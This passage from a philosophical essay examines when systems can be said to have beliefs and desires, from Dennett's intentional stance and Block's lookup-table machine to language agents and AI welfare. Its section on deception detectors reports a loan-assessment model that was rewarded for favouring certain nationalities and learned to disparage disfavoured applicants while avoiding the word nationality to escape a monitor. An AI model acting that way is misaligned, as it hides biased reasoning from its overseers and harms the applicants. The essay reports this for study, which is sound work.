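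The same paper proves that updating works if the restricted class is "closed under trajectory splicing". This means that for any two policies in the class and any history both could produce, the class also contains the policy that follows one until that history has occurred and then switches to the other. The driver's class fails this condition because "Toss a fair coin until you have passed one exit, then leave with probability 0.9" combines two memoryless policies but requires memory. A class of agents that always have at least a 1 per cent chance of taking each available action meets it, because combining two of their policies preserves that minimum. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

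Restricting the class of policies extends Dennett's view, since the observer still predicts a system by asking what would be best for it to do, given its abilities. But the observer has to know those abilities, which usually requires some knowledge of the system's design. Otherwise the observer could choose a class that contains only the system's actual policy, which would make its behaviour optimal for any goal.

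### Seven biscuits

None of these changes allows for someone who believes one thing but fails to see what follows from it. Stich imagines an engineer called Oscar, whose data entail an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger. Oscar doesn't stop the operation, and the factory explodes. Six months later, a mathematician proves the theorem needed to derive the equation from the data. Oscar believed the data but couldn't reasonably have been expected to believe the equation.

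McGregor and colleagues give a simpler example. A child may believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Probability models of the kind they use assign probabilities to possible situations, and these two statements are true in exactly the same situations, so they must have the same probability. Adding an error rate, a bias or a memory limit to the child's policy doesn't help, because the two statements still have the same probability in the attributed belief.

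Suppose the child says that there are seven biscuits in the jar, but answers 47 when asked for the square of that number. A model of her behaviour can include both answers and predict that she will repeat them. If the model has to treat both answers as rational, it might include a misunderstanding of the word "square" or a desire to give a wrong answer. It can't represent her as understanding the question, trying to answer it and multiplying badly, because it describes only what she believes about the jar and what she does, not how she calculates.

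## Does behaviour settle the matter, or do inner workings and origins count?

Suppose a second child also says there are seven biscuits in the jar and that the square of seven is 47, but she is reading her answers off a card. An observer who knows only what the two children say has no reason to treat them differently, yet only the first is trying to multiply. Several philosophers have used more elaborate cases like this to argue that behaviour cannot settle what a system believes, or whether it believes anything.

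### Aunt Bertha on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that holds conversations the way the second child does sums. Its programmers list every string of sentences someone could type in an hour, and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies in character, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues this way until the hour is up.

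Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

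Block used his machine to attack a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it is just as much a problem for Dennett. We can predict the machine's replies well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so by Dennett's criterion the machine seems to be a believer. Chalmers's first reply to Putnam was that a rock would not have responded properly to different inputs. That reply does not rule out Block's machine, because the machine's tape covers every input.

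Dennett thought that only an elaborately organized system could behave that way. In defending Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, he argued that no physically possible machine could pass by storing its answers in advance. Block's own figures support this argument. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

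Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This answers Dennett if Dennett meant that believing is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance, since a merely possible counterexample would refute that claim. Dennett could instead restrict his claim to systems that could actually exist, or require a believer to manage without an impossibly large store of answers. But the second option is a requirement on inner workings, and Block points out that anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

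Block claims only that at least one kind of information processing rules out intelligence. He does not think a believer must process information as people do, and he would count Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent. He admits he cannot say what "richness" his machine lacks, so his argument gives little guidance about a slime mould.

### A body controlled from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and current stimulation, so the body always behaves as a human would. Peacocke denies that it has any beliefs or desires and calls it "just a Martian marionette" (quoted in Byrne's *Interpretivism*).

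Peacocke's example combines remote control with a lookup table. Dennett had already dealt with remote control in his story *Where Am I?* (1978), in which surgeons put his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He goes on thinking and acting much as before. Later, a computer duplicate of his brain takes over the body without anyone noticing. The story suggests that the believer in Peacocke's case would be the body together with whatever controls it, wherever the controller is.

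Byrne also thinks the distance is misleading. He argues that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. The Martians' own thoughts should not matter either. Otherwise an interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians were marionettes controlled from Venus, and whether the Venusians were marionettes too. Without the distance and the Martians, Peacocke's example is much the same as Block's machine with arms and legs, and Dennett needs the same reply to both.

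### Vending machines, robots and genes

Philosophers use *intentionality* for the way a thought or sentence is about something. Searle holds that people's thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, meaning they are about things regardless of how anyone interprets them. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, because its sentences are about things only through people's use of them. Someone who says their lawn is thirsty describes it merely *as if* it had a desire. On Searle's view, success with the intentional stance cannot show that a system has more than as-if intentionality.

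*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) uses a vending machine to argue that what an internal state means depends on what the machine is used for. An American machine goes into a certain state whenever it accepts a coin. In the United States, that state means "a quarter", and accepting a metal slug is an error. Panama's quarter-balboas were for many years struck from the same metal stock as quarters, and the machine responds to both in the same way. If a Panamanian drinks company installs the machine, unaltered, because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same state means "a quarter-balboa", and an American quarter now counts as a slug.

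Searle and Jerry Fodor would accept all this, since they think a vending machine has no intentionality of its own. Dennett thinks the same holds for people. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect their capsule. The owner will be asleep, so the robot has to find its own energy, make plans and decide whether to cooperate with rival robots. If artefacts have only the intentionality their makers give them, the robot only acts as if it were planning. But Dennett follows Richard Dawkins in regarding people as survival machines that natural selection designed for the benefit of their genes. Our intentionality would then derive from our genes and be no more original than the robot's.

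Dennett accepts that genes cannot represent anything and that natural selection has no foresight, so genes seem to have no intentionality to pass on. He replies that selection still favours designs for particular reasons. It favoured hearts, for instance, because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. In his view, such reasons give a creature's inner states whatever meaning they have, and where two accounts of a state's function fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

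The argument makes it hard to deny the robot beliefs just because someone built it for a purpose. It works less well against the view that people's thoughts are about things in their own right. Searle could agree that natural selection explains how thoughts came to be about things and still hold that view, just as a child's height is the child's own even though genes help to explain it. Fred Dretske took a middle position, that an artefact could not be built with original intentionality but could acquire it by learning. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and he doubted that there is one.

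The vending machine also creates a problem for Dennett's own criterion. An observer in Panama will predict the same clicks and rejected coins whether they read the state as "quarter" or "quarter-balboa". Dennett chooses between the readings by asking why someone installed the machine, so he does not rely on its behaviour alone.

### What each formal theory looks at

Most of the formal theories use only behaviour, but some also use internal states. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that can also take account of how a system came to be. The table shows how each approach would treat Block's machine.

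| Evidence | Examples | Result for Block's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or possible behaviour | Ramsey, inverse planning, Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, McGregor and colleagues | The same as for a person who would say the same things |
| Behaviour and internal states | McCarthy, the logic of knowledge, interpretation maps | Many consistent readings |
| Origins | Kenton and colleagues | Depends on whether the observer includes the programmers |

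Interpretation maps take the machine's internal states into account, yet they still let it count as having beliefs. If the programmers arrange the strings as a branching tree, the machine's place in the tree records every sentence so far. An observer can choose any hypotheses and any prior, work out the posterior after each possible conversation, and assign it to the matching place in the tree. The machine's states will always update consistently, because no two conversations lead to the same place. A person forgets most of what they hear, so the consistency test allows fewer readings of their internal states than of the machine's.

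Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would have adapted their behaviour if their actions had affected the world differently. A mouse that goes right to reach some cheese counts as an agent if it would have gone left had that been the way to the cheese. A rock that happens to be the ideal size to block a pipe does not count, because it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

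They represent this with two-layer causal diagrams. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as the mouse's step and whether it gets the cheese, and the other contains the rules by which each variable depends on its causes, including the mouse's policy. The observer changes a rule, for example by altering how slippery the floor is, and checks whether the policy changes in response. To separate ends from means, the observer also cuts causal links. If the mouse stops caring where the cheese is when cheese no longer relieves hunger, it wanted the cheese only as a means. MacDermott and colleagues' score cannot make this distinction.

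The result depends on how long the system has to adapt. A mouse might keep eating useless cheese for the rest of its life, while natural selection might remove the taste for it from its descendants. Similarly, if someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so it fails on its own. But an engineer who had known about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently, so it passes if the observer includes the design process. Block's machine also fails on its own and passes when its design process is included, which fits his view that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

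The test is also harder to apply if a policy covers every possible history, as it does for McGregor and colleagues. Such a policy already includes the response to any change the system could notice. A mouse that discovers by trial and error that left now leads to the cheese is following another branch of the same policy. An observer must therefore decide which changes the policy already allows for and which would produce a new policy.

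### Are credences real inner states?

Scientists face a similar dispute about people. Many psychologists model perception and movement as Bayesian inference, and their models often predict experimental results accurately. Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* defends a realist reading of the successful models. On this reading, the brain really has states that assign degrees of belief, and these states cause what people perceive and do. Instrumentalists accept only that the brain behaves as if it had such states.

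Block supports the as-if reading with an experiment on pea plants. Researchers split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, one constant and one variable. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. The same pattern can maximise expected utility. If a plant needs 5 units and one pot always supplies 3, a pot that supplies 0 or 6 at random is better because it sometimes supplies enough. Yet pea plants have no nervous system and presumably no degrees of belief. Block suggests that evolution may likewise have made human perception conform to Bayesian rules without giving the brain any representations of probability.

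Rescorla agrees that the plant has no credences, but points out that nobody has offered a detailed Bayesian model of its roots. Psychologists propose priors for people and use them to predict varied results, but the researchers did not do this for the plant. He makes the same complaint about Dennett's lectern.

His main argument concerns what happens when priors change. In one experiment, people moved through a virtual environment and judged how far they had gone. Their estimates shifted towards the average distance in the session. Suppose that average is 10 metres, and a person's sensory estimate of the latest distance is 14. If the brain weights the prior and the sensory estimate equally, it will settle on 12. In a session that averages 20 metres, the same sensations will produce an estimate of 17. A realist expects this shift, because the prior has changed to match recent experience. The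 participants received almost no feedback, so they could not have learned the new responses through reward.

Block replies that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. A lookup table covering every sequence of distances would indeed produce the same estimates, but it would have to list the shift case by case, whereas the realist derives it from a single assumption. Rescorla compares his argument to the case for subatomic particles, which is also an inference to the best available explanation. Researchers have proposed several ways neurons could encode probabilities, for instance through the number of times they fire, but none is well confirmed yet.

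Realism requires more than a consistent interpretation map. A realist has to say which of the two readings of the coin-counting machine, if either, describes states that help cause its behaviour.

### Language models

Recent disputes about attribution often concern language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

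Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists identify these states with tendencies to act, and the agent tends to act in ways that would bring about a party if its records were correct. Interpretivists can point out that the party unifies many conversations that would otherwise have little in common, much as Bennett thinks a desire for food unifies an animal's behaviour. Representationalists can point to the English sentences in the agent's files, which affect what it does next.

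Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that language agents may not have beliefs on every theory. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so an unconscious agent would be at most a borderline believer. Those who define beliefs by how psychologists find that human minds work may also exclude language agents. The representationalist case seems the most open to challenge, because Searle would say that the English sentences in the agent's files get their meaning from English speakers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would then need to show that the agent's use of a sentence gives it meaning for the agent.

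*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) uses the intentional stance more cautiously. List thinks Dennett's definition of an intentional system makes agency depend too much on the interpreter, and he instead treats success with the stance as evidence of real agency. He compares this to believing in gravity because it explains so much, and to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive but does not make them able to. Like McGregor and colleagues, he denies that a mechanistic description competes with one in terms of goals.

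List's version handles Block's machine better. The machine's replies would be evidence of agency, but discovering the tape would outweigh them. By Bayes' rule, however, successfully predicting a system with the stance is strong evidence of agency only if that success would be much less likely without agency. A system trained on human writing might well talk as if it had beliefs whether or not it was an agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality. List relies partly on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question.

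Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept Dennett's view of belief but find it hard to apply. They want to know when a model is trying to make someone believe something false. An observer who knows any two of what a system believes, what it wants and what it does can often work out the third. With an animal, the observer can usually assume that it wants things such as food and safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

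A model's apparent beliefs can also change with a few words of context, and it may take a description of a situation as a cue to role-play. In a conversation, the observer cannot easily check what the model says against what it does, because it only speaks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing that way.

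Looking inside the model does not automatically settle such questions. Researchers can train a classifier to detect deception from a model's internal activity, but they first need examples they know to be deceptive. They can also train a model on documents that assert a falsehood, but to find out whether it now believes the falsehood, they have to run the same tests as before.

These difficulties do not refute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that language agents have some beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues doubt that observers can tell which ones a given model has, and this doubt is strongest for models that only converse. An agent with lasting records and a stated goal gives an observer more evidence, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems whose actions could contradict their statements.

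### Belief, consciousness and moral status

None of this shows that a language model feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Most theories of belief allow this, including Dennett's, since we can predict a chess computer's moves without supposing that it feels pain when it loses. People are much more sceptical about conscious machines than about machines with goals. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it.

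Moral status is a further question that depends on what makes a life go well. If only felt pleasure and pain matter, an unconscious agent has no welfare, however many desires it has. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an agent's desires may be enough for it to have welfare. Oesterheld's proposal to add up the preferences of every physical structure relies on a view of the second kind.

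Anyone who takes the second view has to be careful about what counts as a desire, because a loose definition would imply that a thermostat is better off whenever the room is warm enough. Chris Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction to something contributes to welfare, not a mere disposition to bring it about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by working out how to achieve its basic goals. The agent that planned the party might meet this condition, but the thermostat would not, because it does not work out how to achieve anything.
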